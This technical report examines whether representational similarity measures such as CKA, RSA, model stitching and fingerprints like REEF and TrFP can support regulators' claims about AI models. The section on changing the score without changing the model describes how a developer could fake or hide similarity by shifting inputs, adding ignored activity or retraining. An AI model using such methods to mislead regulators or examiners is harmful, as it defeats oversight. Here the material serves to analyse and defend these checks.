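Part of the mismatch between similarity scores and behaviour is mathematical, so a better benchmark wouldn't remove it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied how a model turns its final representation of an input into probabilities. Each possible output, such as a word or an image label, has its own vector. The model takes the inner product of this vector with the input's representation, and a higher value gives that output a higher probability.

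It was already known that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that when the probabilities are only nearly the same, the representations need not be even nearly related in this way.

In an invented example, two image classifiers each have two units in their last layer and the same four labels. Model A places the label vectors at the points of a compass, with cat at north, dog at east, truck at south and car at west. Model B swaps dog and truck. In both models, the representation of every image has length 1 and points at the correct label.

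Both models label an image of a cat "cat" and differ only in the probabilities they give the other labels. A gives "truck" the lowest probability, because it lies opposite "cat", while B gives "dog" the lowest. If the label vectors have length 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 91%, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs is 0.13. This standard measure is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the vectors have length 10, "cat" gets 99.99% and the divergence falls to 0.0005. The representations are the same in both cases, so with equal numbers of images per label, their CKA stays at 0.50. No linear map turns A's representations into B's, because cats and trucks are opposite each other in A and at right angles in B.

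Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme pair. As they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation (the score used in CCA) never rose above about 0.001.

Something similar happened in trained networks. In one image classifier, trucks ended up between cars and ships, while in a second training run they ended up between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of 0.55. Their outputs diverged by about 1.1, so this pair illustrates the mechanism but isn't a case of nearly identical outputs.

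Language models often have only a few plausible next words and give the rest of the vocabulary negligible probability, so two models can differ on many unlikely words. A regulator can't always ignore these differences, because a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will still appear regularly in a product with a billion users. The KL divergence gives such an answer almost no weight.

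The paper also proves a result in the other direction, using a stricter distance between outputs. This distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so a disagreement between one in a million and one in a billion counts heavily. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a measure designed for the proof, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0001 for a layer of width 4,096. The image classifiers above had only two units in the last layer, so the bound required a distance below 0.25, but theirs was about 1.55. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks came closer to each other in both outputs and representations, but the widest had 256 units per layer. The theory covers only the final layer, and extending it to earlier ones is an open problem.

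Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give an example in which the outputs are exactly the same. Both networks use two features, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A has M units that compute the first feature and one that computes the second. Network B has one unit for the first feature and M for the second. In each network, the next layer divides a feature's weight among its copies, so the copies have no effect on the output. The Gram matrices still count every copy, and the score becomes

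CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 1 with one copy of each feature, but falls to 0.60 with three copies, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. A linear map still converts either representation into the other without error. Training is unlikely to produce a hundred exact copies of a unit, but amplifying a feature affects the Gram matrix in the same way as copying it. Networks may well differ in how strongly they express the features they share, and a developer could also introduce such differences on purpose.

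To fix this, Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct feature once, at a standard size, before computing CKA. The two networks above would then score 1. But an examiner would first have to identify the distinct features. Yamins and Nayebi leave tests on real models to future work.

There is also reason to be careful with studies that rank similarity measures by how well they track behaviour. In 2024, Bo and colleagues found that RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than linear regression from one network to another. But their sample mixed trained networks with random ones, which behave very differently. A measure could therefore rank well just by telling the two kinds apart, which a regulator doesn't need help with.

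### Same geometry, different cues

High scores can also be misleading. RSA compares how far apart each model places pairs of inputs, but these distances don't show why the model separates them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks that receive high similarity scores even though they separate inputs for different reasons.

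They trained one image network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. For a second network, they added a single coloured pixel to every training image, in a position that depended on the image's class. They chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the first network's representation also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance when it was absent.

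On images that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks, even though one was recognising animals and vehicles and the other was locating the pixel. The score was much lower when Dujmović and colleagues assigned the pixel positions without regard to the first network's geometry, and it was low for every version on images without the pixel.

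In a repeat of the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, a network that relied entirely on a small patch matched the monkeys' neural activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that such a coincidence could arise without anyone designing it, because real categories are nested. Cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, in shape, colour and texture. A network that uses only texture could therefore arrange the categories much like one that uses only shape.

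The same problem probably arises with language models. Requests for help with a chemical weapon tend to contain chemical names, so a model that reacts to the names and a model that detects the intention could arrange a set of test prompts in nearly the same way. The first would be much easier to fool. The difference would be hard to see in a score based on typical prompts, but it might show up if the examiner added harmless questions full of alarming words and dangerous questions in innocent language.

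The image results in ReSi support this approach. In its example with the image network ResNet18, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all separated the models perfectly by how much they relied on a shortcut. This result differs from the pixel experiment's because ReSi's test images contained random shortcuts that no longer matched the labels, so models that relied on the shortcut arranged the images differently from models that didn't. However, an examiner can only separate cues that someone has thought of.

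### Joining two models together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The examiner cuts both networks at some layer and connects the first part of model A to the second part of model B through a small layer that applies a linear map and adds a constant. The examiner trains only this added layer. If the combined network works about as well as B, A's representation contains what the second part of B needs, in a form that a linear map can convert.

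Stitching is closer to behaviour than CKA is, because it measures performance on a task that the examiner chooses. It also isn't affected by differences in emphasis, since the trainable layer can undo them. Under stitching, the two networks with duplicated units would match perfectly.

Stitching can still overstate similarity. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, followed up a finding by Smith and colleagues that networks trained to use different cues can be stitched together successfully. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images where the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. When they joined the first part of the pixel-trained network to the ordinary network at a deep layer, the combination agreed closely with the ordinary network, even though its first part mainly detected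 pixels. Both networks had largely determined the class by that layer, so the trainable layer between them only had to convert one network's answers into the other's.

In another experiment, neither network had been trained on images containing the pixels, but the trainable layer that joined the networks had. The layer learned to use the pixels, which made the networks look more compatible than they were.

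Their alternative accounts for image differences that barely change a network's activations. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until model A's activations at the cut are almost the same as for a real photograph. B may still respond to the adjusted image as noise. They train the joining layer on many such images, using B's responses to them as the target. If B responds to the artificial images much as it does to the photographs, the layer learns to translate A's activations into B's, and the combined network works on real images. Otherwise the targets are meaningless and the combined network fails.

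With this method, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. Agreement also declined in a sensible order: it was highest for a network joined to itself, followed by one with a different seed, one trained with a different objective, and the pixel network. The method also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching had rated the two kinds as similar on normal images.

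Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the method against. It would be harder to apply to language models because text consists of separate tokens, which an examiner can't adjust gradually like the pixels of an image, and because models with different tokenizers don't produce matching rows of activations. Stitching also requires running parts of both companies' models together, whereas CKA needs only their Gram matrices. Stitching is therefore better suited to checking a surprising result than to routine comparison.

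### What high and low scores support

A CKA very close to 1 comes with a guarantee. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a rotation and a single change of scale will then turn one representation into a close approximation of the other. "Very close" is a demanding condition, though. As a share of the variance in the representation being approximated, the error in their general bound is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA) / PR)

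where r can be as large as the two widths added together and PR is that representation's participation ratio. For two layers of width 4,096 and a participation ratio of 50, a CKA of 0.99 gives a limit of 1.8, or 180% of the variance, which is no guarantee at all. To limit the error to 10%, CKA would have to be about 0.99997. The bound covers the worst case and typical errors are probably much smaller, but an examiner who wants to know the error should fit the map and measure it.

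Even a perfect score applies only to one layer and one set of inputs. If a company retrains only the layers after the one the examiner measures, CKA between the old and new versions at that layer stays at exactly 1, however much the model's answers change. A high score is therefore evidence that two models arrange these inputs similarly at that layer, mainly along the directions with the most variance, but not that they use the same cues or refuse the same requests.

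A low score is even weaker evidence of how models behave. Yamins and Nayebi write that "low raw CKA by itself proves little", because the models may differ only in how strongly they express the same features. Failing to find a good linear map is stronger evidence of a difference, provided that the examiner uses enough inputs and tests the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. If both models have the same vocabulary and width and meet the condition on their vectors, failing to find such a map at the final layer shows that their output probabilities differ somewhere, but the difference may be confined to words that neither model is likely to produce.

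The main theorems in *Contravariance Theory* support a more optimistic view. If two networks solve the same difficult task, neither has redundant units, and a linear map relates their final layers, then their earlier layers must also match, down to individual units, apart from rare exceptions. For transformers, the linear match extends back through the residual stream, but the individual units there need not correspond. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure hardly matters when the task is hard enough.

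They don't know how closely real networks meet these conditions and call for experiments to find out. Companies also train their models towards different behaviour after pretraining, so the models' tasks aren't quite the same. If the theory does apply to frontier models, all sufficiently capable models would be alike up to a linear map. A high score for this kind of similarity between a new model and an approved one would then give a regulator only weak evidence that the new model is equally safe.

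## Can a developer change the score without changing what the model does?

A developer can change the score without changing what the model does, at least in small networks. Researchers have raised and lowered centered kernel alignment (CKA) almost at will in image classifiers with little change in accuracy, and the main theorem behind this holds for representations of any size. But nobody seems to have published such an attempt on a frontier-scale model. It is also much easier to make similar models look different than to make different models look alike.

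### Moving some of the inputs

The theorem comes from Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take a representation X with centred columns and make an altered copy. In the copy, a subset S of the inputs stays where it was, and all the other inputs move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

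limit = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] × √PR

ρ is the share of inputs that do not move, so the first factor is small when S is small. In the second factor, m is the average row of S, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the rows. This ratio is low if the rows in S point in many directions and cancel out. PR is the participation ratio of X, the number of dimensions it effectively uses.

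Suppose one tenth of the inputs are not shifted, the ratio of squared lengths is 0.2, and the participation ratio is 25, whose square root is 5. The limit is then 0.111 × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11, even though the copy differs from the original only by a single shift.

The score falls because, as the two groups move far apart, the copy's Gram matrix reflects little except which group each input belongs to. The score then approaches the CKA between X and that two-way split. Because of centring, moving nine tenths of the inputs one way has the same effect as moving the other tenth the opposite way. With the same figures, shifting a tenth of the inputs by only five times the typical row length, in a direction along which X barely varies, lowers CKA to about 0.2.

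Shifting a layer's representations can change the similarity score without affecting the model's output. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, that layer computes exactly what it did before.

If only one of n inputs moves, the first factor becomes 1/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an input whose row originally had average length, CKA approaches 0.0005 as that input moves farther. This is also the null baseline for the pair, since a representation dominated by one outlier has a participation ratio of about 1. Moving one input in 10,000 can therefore make a model score no more similar to its original version than an unrelated model would. But the input has to move about 45 times the typical row length to bring CKA down to 0.7, and about 140 times to bring it down to 0.1.

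Davari and colleagues checked both cases on the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the representations of one class of images away from the rest, CKA soon fell to about zero, yet a single linear classifier could sort more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image's representation also lowered the score, but it had to move much farther. In a test on artificial data, CKA with a Gaussian kernel dropped just as linear CKA did, except at the narrowest kernel width, which Davari and colleagues consider much less informative.

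### Patterns made to order

Researchers often study how a network is organised using a grid of CKA scores between every pair of its layers. Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to match target grids they had chosen, some deliberately silly, while keeping the outputs close to the originals.

| Network | Imposed pattern (linear CKA) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
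| Small image classifier | First and last layers alike | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| | All layers alike | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| | All layers unlike | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| | Pictures, such as a carrot or a Christmas tree | 85.9% | 85.3% to 85.7% |
| ResNet-34, double width | Grid of the standard-width network | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, four times the width | Grid of the standard-width network | 93.7% | 94.1% |
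| ResNet-34, five times the width | Grid of the standard-width network | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Vision transformer | All blocks alike | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| | All blocks unlike | 88.7% | 85.2% |

The small classifiers also remained about as accurate on images with fog, blur and other corruptions, averaging between 65.5% and 66.0% compared with 66.0% originally. The ResNet results show that an owner could erase the block of near-identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues found in very wide networks.

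Some changes reduced accuracy more. With a Gaussian kernel, making all the layers of the small classifier unlike each other reduced its accuracy to 84.3% at one kernel width and 81.7% at another. These two drops and the vision transformer's drop to 85.2% all came from pushing similarity down everywhere, which may be harder than pushing it up. But with linear CKA, the small classifier's accuracy showed no such difference between the two directions.

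These experiments changed the scores between layers of one network, but a regulator would compare two companies' models. The formula is the same in both cases, though nobody has shown that the loss in accuracy is also the same.

A developer may be able to get a high score without any manipulation, by arguing for comparing an early layer. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though the learned filters looked completely different and differed in how useful they were to a linear classifier. Early layers are still close to the raw pixels, so part of the score probably reflects the images themselves. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses a corrected form of CKA meant to remove this confounding, and still finds the early layers of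 its trained models almost identical.

### Activity that the model ignores

Adding irrelevant activity can also hide a similarity. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train small recurrent networks to solve familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways by penalising resemblance to a standard solution. They noticed that a network can lower its score on many similarity measures by keeping the standard solution in some of its dimensions and filling the rest with noise that has no effect on the output.

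If the original representation uses k dimensions and strong noise is spread over very many others, CKA on n inputs falls to at most about √(k/n). With k = 25 and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.05, again roughly the null baseline. Qian and Pehlevan reach the same conclusion for RSA, but the last step of their derivation looks wrong. They analyse RSA as a plain cosine between two tables of squared distances, and their expression equals the mean of the original's squared distances divided by their root mean square, which stays well above zero. RSA does fall towards zero when it uses the usual correlation, because distances caused by noise are unrelated to the original ones.

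The amount of noise needed to change the score depends on the measure. The table gives invented examples for a representation with a participation ratio of 25, assuming many inputs and noise unrelated to the original activity. The last two columns show how much of one representation's variance a linear map can predict from the other.

| Added activity | CKA | Normalised Procrustes | Altered version predicted from original | Original predicted from altered version |
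|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much variance as the original, in one direction | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ten times the variance, over 1,000 directions | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

CKA is more vulnerable to noise concentrated in one direction, while Procrustes is more vulnerable to large amounts of noise spread thinly. The last column stays at 1 because a linear map can still recover the original solution. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised networks from which the original solution could be predicted this way. The resulting networks used different internal dynamics and behaved differently in unusual conditions, sometimes better than the standard networks and sometimes worse. With the penalty, a low score reflected a real difference, at least in networks of 128 units.

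*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account for networks with one hidden layer. It proves that a broad class of weight changes that preserve a network's function can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer. Networks with the same function can therefore have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices, and networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. In one example, the added features cancelled out in the output but closely matched the geometry of a different solution, which made the network's overall geometry more similar to that solution's. Networks with more spare units have more room for such changes.

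### Who would want which score?

The incentive depends on which claim the regulator is testing.

| Claim | Score a developer may want | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Low | To hide that it built on someone else's model |
| Change | High | To avoid updating a safety report |
| Equivalence | Low | To avoid being counted among several near-copies |
| Transfer | High | To skip tests by resembling a model that has passed them |

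If a regulator tells a company to fix a flaw, the company may want a low similarity score between the old and new versions of its model, as evidence that it did something. A company that accuses a rival of copying wants a high score between the two companies' models, so the comparison should use a version of the accuser's model saved before the dispute began.

A developer can make its model look different from another without knowing anything about the other model. It only has to add a large component to its own model's representations that doesn't affect its output. To fake similarity, the developer needs to know, at least roughly, how the reference model arranges the probe inputs. It has this information if the reference is an open model or, for a claim about change, its own model's previous version, but usually not if the reference is a competitor's closed model.

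A high CKA score can be easier to fake than it sounds. If one direction holds 90% of the reference's variance, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* found in the middle layers of some language models, a representation that matches only that direction scores at least 0.99, though the two models could differ in everything else. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they adjusted random numbers until they resembled recordings from monkeys' brains. In one of five datasets, the numbers reached a CKA close to 1 but carried less information about the monkeys' task than the recordings. However, these numbers were not produced by a working network.

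### How far the evidence reaches

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never meet the changes they describe. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) offers some support for this in ordinary research. It rechecked an earlier CKA finding about networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and measures that assess similarity differently gave results that agreed with it. But Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is "not known, consistent, or controlled", as it is for a regulator examining a private company's model.

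A limited search found only one evasion test on a language model, in *REEF* (2024), which proposes using CKA to detect copied models. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to reduce its measured similarity to the original. The similarity did not fall when the training also included a normal task. When reducing similarity was the only goal, the model lost the ability to write and repeated the word "and".

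*REEF* concludes that developers can't evade detection by training a model to be less similar to another, but its experiment doesn't show that. The experiment penalised similarity between the two models' logits, the scores from which a model picks its next word. Pushing these apart changes the model's output almost by definition, so unsurprisingly the model stopped working properly. A developer trying to evade detection would keep the output the same and change a hidden layer, which the experiment didn't test.

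Large transformers may be harder to alter than small image networks. Many later layers read from the residual stream, and all of them would have to ignore the added activity. The model also rescales the stream regularly, so a very large component shrinks everything else on the affected inputs unless the weights compensate. But some language models already work well with a few units whose activations run into the thousands. It's therefore unclear how much capability a frontier model would lose, and experiments on small networks can't answer this.

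### Defences and their gaps

Keeping the probe inputs secret prevents a developer from treating them differently from other inputs, but it does little against a change that affects all inputs, such as added noise. Davari and colleagues found that the ResNets they had altered using CIFAR-10 kept their new patterns on scans of lymph-node tissue, which look nothing like the training photographs. Secrecy probably helps more against faked similarity, because the developer has to imitate the reference on inputs it hasn't seen.

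Checking for outliers would catch the crudest changes. When Davari and colleagues plotted an altered network's activations along their two main directions, a group of images from one class stood visibly apart from the rest. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs would expose a single displaced point, but not a shift of half the inputs or noise spread evenly over all of them. Models that haven't been tampered with can also have extreme activations, so an outlier is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

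Some measures limit how much a few inputs can affect the score. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called the triplet similarity index. The score is the share of input triplets for which both models agree on which of the second and third inputs is closer to the first. Unrelated models score about 0.5. When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the inputs far enough, CKA and two neighbourhood measures dropped to near zero, but the triplet index cannot fall below about 0.94 however far those inputs move. The neighbourhood measures failed because they ranked neighbours by inner product, so one input with a very long vector could disrupt the neighbour lists of all the others. Ranking by ordinary distance should largely avoid this.

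The guarantee falls to 0.73 if a tenth of the inputs move and to 0.51, about chance level, if a fifth do. It does not cover noise that affects every input.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, but this helps only if the measures fail in different ways. RSA and CKA are a poor pair. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that they are equivalent under certain conditions, and Yamins and Nayebi expect them to rise and fall together. Procrustes is a more useful addition. On the one dataset where Cloos and colleagues mapped the possible combinations of scores, data with a high Procrustes score always had a high CKA score, but data with a high CKA score could have a much lower Procrustes score. A developer faking similarity would therefore find it harder to get a high score on Procrustes than on CKA.

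The triplet index can detect changes that other measures miss. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the inputs form two distant clusters, and swapping inputs within one of them lowers the triplet index. CKA stays close to 1, and neighbour overlap stays at exactly 1 with the right number of neighbours.

If copying is suspected, the examiner should also test how well a linear map predicts the original model's activations from the suspect's, since added noise doesn't affect this prediction. The test needs many more inputs than units, and a good prediction doesn't prove copying. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that, in small linear networks, predictability depended mainly on the type of solution each network had learned, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

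The regulator also has to decide in advance what happens when the measures disagree. If a company benefits from a high score, as with transfer, the regulator can require every measure to be high, so the company would have to manipulate all of them at once. If the company benefits from a low score, as with derivation, one high score should be enough for the regulator to investigate further. Both rules make evasion harder but also cause more false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured how much performance a working language model loses when its developer manipulates several measures at once.

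A fixed pipeline prevents a company from choosing a calculation that gives it a favourable score. Cloos and colleagues count at least 12 versions of CKA alone, and their software collects about 100 measures from 14 packages. But a published pipeline gives a developer a precise target to train against. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measures and the rules for combining them, then draw the probe inputs and the layer at random after the company has committed to a model. To change the score, the developer would then have to alter many layers in a way that still works on unfamiliar inputs. A company could still submit activations that its model never produced. No similarity measure can detect this, so regulators would need secure hardware and inspection to address it.

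## Can the measures show that one company's model was derived from another's?

The measures can sometimes show that one model was derived from another. If a model keeps most of its parent's weights, CKA between the two can exceed 0.99, far above the usual score for unrelated models. But a score between 0.6 and 0.8 is weak evidence of copying, because independently trained models now often score in that range, as do some real derivatives. Comparing the weights directly produces fewer false alarms. Neither approach is well suited to detecting a model that learned only from another model's outputs.

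### What a derived model inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only slightly. Two separately trained models start from different random weights, and nothing in training pulls one model's weights towards the other's. This is why related models in Sweeney's study kept nearly all their units in the same positions, while separately trained models did not.

A unit's position in a layer is arbitrary, so two models are very unlikely to have thousands of matching units in the same positions by coincidence. The way a model arranges its inputs is less arbitrary, because it depends partly on the language and the training data, which competitors largely share. CKA compares only this arrangement and ignores the positions of units, which are some of the best evidence that one model was derived from another.

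Activations can still be useful because weights are hard to compare once someone has changed a model's shape. Pruning, for example, can leave a model with narrower layers than its parent. The two models' weight matrices then have different dimensions, but CKA can compare their activations.

### How REEF works

*REEF* turns this into a test with four steps:

1. Take 200 text samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to reveal whether models repeat common falsehoods.
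2. Run them through both models and record the activations of the last token at layer 18.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two matrices, which have 200 rows each.
4. Treat a high score as evidence that one model came from the other. Later studies use 0.5 as the cut-off.

In the original tests, with Llama-2-7B as the parent, derived models scored 0.9973 at layer 18, while unrelated models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, scored 0.2223. The score stayed high even after heavy modification. Llemma-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained on up to 700 billion more tokens, about a third as many as in the original training, scored 0.9962.

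Some of the other results are less convincing. *REEF* reports the same three scores, to four decimal places, for three pruned Llama models and for three unconnected models that went into a merged chatbot, so one set is probably a copying error.

Another of *REEF*'s results undermines the cut-off. FuseLLM-7B merges Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B using their output probabilities. It scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B, and *REEF* counts all three as correctly identified parents. CKA scores obey the triangle inequality when converted to angles, so Llama-2-7B itself must score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA on the same inputs and layer. OpenLLaMA's developers trained it from scratch, so these figures imply that an unrelated pair can score well above 0.5.

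### A re-test on newer models

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven more recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. It used the base version of each model and the instruct version, which the developer had trained further to follow instructions. These 14 versions form seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

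| Pairs | Average ordinary CKA | Average debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions of one model | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated models | 0.718 | 0.646 |

With ordinary CKA, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Debiasing removes the similarity expected by chance, but it lowered the average for unrelated pairs by only 0.07, and the scores of related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruct version (0.674).

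Alibaba built both of those models and may have trained them on much the same data, so the pair doesn't represent two competitors well. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different companies and scored 0.774 in a separate comparison of the base models, where the average was 0.69. That average fell to 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random numbers. Architecture and inputs therefore produce a good part of the score, and training adds more, which fits the evidence that independently trained models converge.

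It is unclear why *REEF*'s unrelated models scored so much lower. The models in the re-test are mostly newer and may have more training data in common, or the two research groups may have prepared the activations differently.

The re-test reproduced *REEF*'s results for fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, which all scored at least 0.995, but not its results for pruned versions. *REEF* gives scores of 0.94 to 0.97 for three versions of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, which its developers cut down from Llama-2-7B. Tang and colleagues got 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42, all below the average for unrelated pairs. With a cut-off of 0.5, the test would wrongly classify the last of these as not derived from Llama-2-7B.

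### Picking the parent from a line-up

A regulator may suspect that a model has an undisclosed parent, meaning a model it was derived from, without knowing which one. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) built a benchmark for this situation in *Beyond QA Matching*, using 34 open models. It has 22 suspect models whose parents are publicly documented and a list of 19 candidate parents that includes close relatives of the true parents.

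REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and in the top three in 21. The average ranks that Zeng and colleagues report imply that, in the other seven cases, the parent came second five times, third once and seventh once.

They also give REEF's AUC, the chance that a true parent outscores a randomly chosen non-parent. It was 0.968 against candidates from other model families and 0.951 against all non-parents. These figures look better than 15 out of 22 because AUC compares the parent with one non-parent at a time. Each suspect had about 18 non-parents, and if each non-parent has a 5% chance of outscoring the parent, about one will do so on average.

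Zeng and colleagues' own test, BReF, needs no activations and did better. It makes 13 small edits to the wording or layout of multiple-choice questions and records how the probabilities a model gives the four answers shift. BReF ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. That fell to between 18 and 20 when Zeng and colleagues changed the order of the answers, and to 19 when they used all 971 questions instead of the 25 to which each pair of models responded most strongly. Still, a regulator should probably try a test like this before demanding access to a model's internals.

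No similarity score shows who copied whom. The benchmark specifies in advance which model is the suspect, but CKA gives the same score if the two models are swapped. CKA would also be high if two companies had each fine-tuned the same open model, which that model's licence may well allow. Zeng and colleagues warn that even their own score is not "standalone proof of causal lineage or legal ownership".

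### The false-positive rate that matters

The benchmark and the re-test reach seemingly different results on REEF because they measure different things. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every related pair scored 0.9 and every unrelated pair 0.7, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would class every pair as related. In REEF's real scores, related pairs usually rank above unrelated ones, but the cut-off is much too low, and no other cut-off separates all the pairs correctly.

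A stricter cut-off, such as 0.95, would still catch lightly modified copies of Llama 2. It would miss five of the six pruned models in the re-test and many of the newer instruct models, whose average similarity to their own base version was 0.84. A regulator that wants to avoid false accusations may accept those misses, but it could not then treat a low score as proof that a model was not derived from another.

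To judge an accusation, the regulator needs to know how often a model of the same kind that was not derived from the accuser's would score as high as the accused company's model. A suitable comparison group would be models with a similar architecture, trained independently in the same period on much the same web text. Older or very different models would make the false-positive rate look too low. If the accuser searched through many models, layers or measures before finding a striking match, the comparison group has to go through the same search.

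Screening a whole market requires an even lower false-positive rate. Suppose a regulator compares 20 models, which make 190 pairs, and five of those pairs are related. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would flag about nine unrelated pairs and at most five related ones, so most of the flags would be wrong.

### Weights and trajectories

Tang and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, with 14 source models and 56 candidates from the same seven families. The candidates included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. The comparison covered REEF and two methods that use weights. PCS takes the cosine between two models' weights, and ICS takes the cosine between combinations of weights that don't change when the units are reordered.

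Their own method, TrFP, follows how the activations change on the way through the model. If h₀ is the last token's list of activations at the start and hₗ is the list after l layers, TrFP records three numbers for each input and layer:

- the size of the layer's change relative to what it received, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the difference between this number and the previous layer's, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the distance from the starting point, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

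It then subtracts from each of the three numbers its average over the probe inputs, since otherwise the pattern common to all inputs would dominate. It also puts the three on a comparable scale. The score is the average cosine between two models' sets of three numbers at the same relative depth. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering the units doesn't affect them.

Two models may arrive at similar arrangements of their inputs through different steps. How a model divides those steps among its layers is probably more arbitrary than the final arrangement, so a match in that division would be better evidence that one model was derived from the other.

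| Method | What it compares | Average score, related | Average score, unrelated | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

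The last two columns use a cut-off of 0.5. The results for PCS leave out seven compressed models, whose weights it can't read.

Neither weight method came close to flagging an unrelated pair of models as related, but both missed derived models that had changed a great deal. PCS was about 0.03 or lower for the pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, and ICS was only 0.02 for Llemma-7B. It therefore makes sense to compare weights first, and activations only if pruning or long retraining could have hidden a match.

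TrFP was the only one of the four with no errors, and it correctly cleared 672 pairs. If the pairs were independent, we could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.5%. But they come from only seven families, which make 21 combinations. If all the pairs in a combination tend to pass or fail together, the rate could be as high as 13%. None of the seven source families has more than 14 billion parameters, and *REEF* also looked nearly perfect in its own tests, so it would be premature to rely on TrFP before other groups have tried it.

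Developers can deliberately weaken fingerprints of this kind, which is another reason not to treat a low score as clearing a suspect.

### When the student only sees outputs

A model distilled from a teacher's outputs may share none of the teacher's weights, and it may inherit weights from a different model. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its own R1 model. A comparison of weights should reveal the link to Alibaba's model but not the link to R1.

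Tests for distillation therefore look at what the student finds predictable. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, start by collecting answers from several possible teachers. They measure how probable the student finds each answer, and compare this with how probable an earlier model from the same line finds it:

score of a teacher = average of (log-probability per token under the student − log-probability per token under the earlier model)

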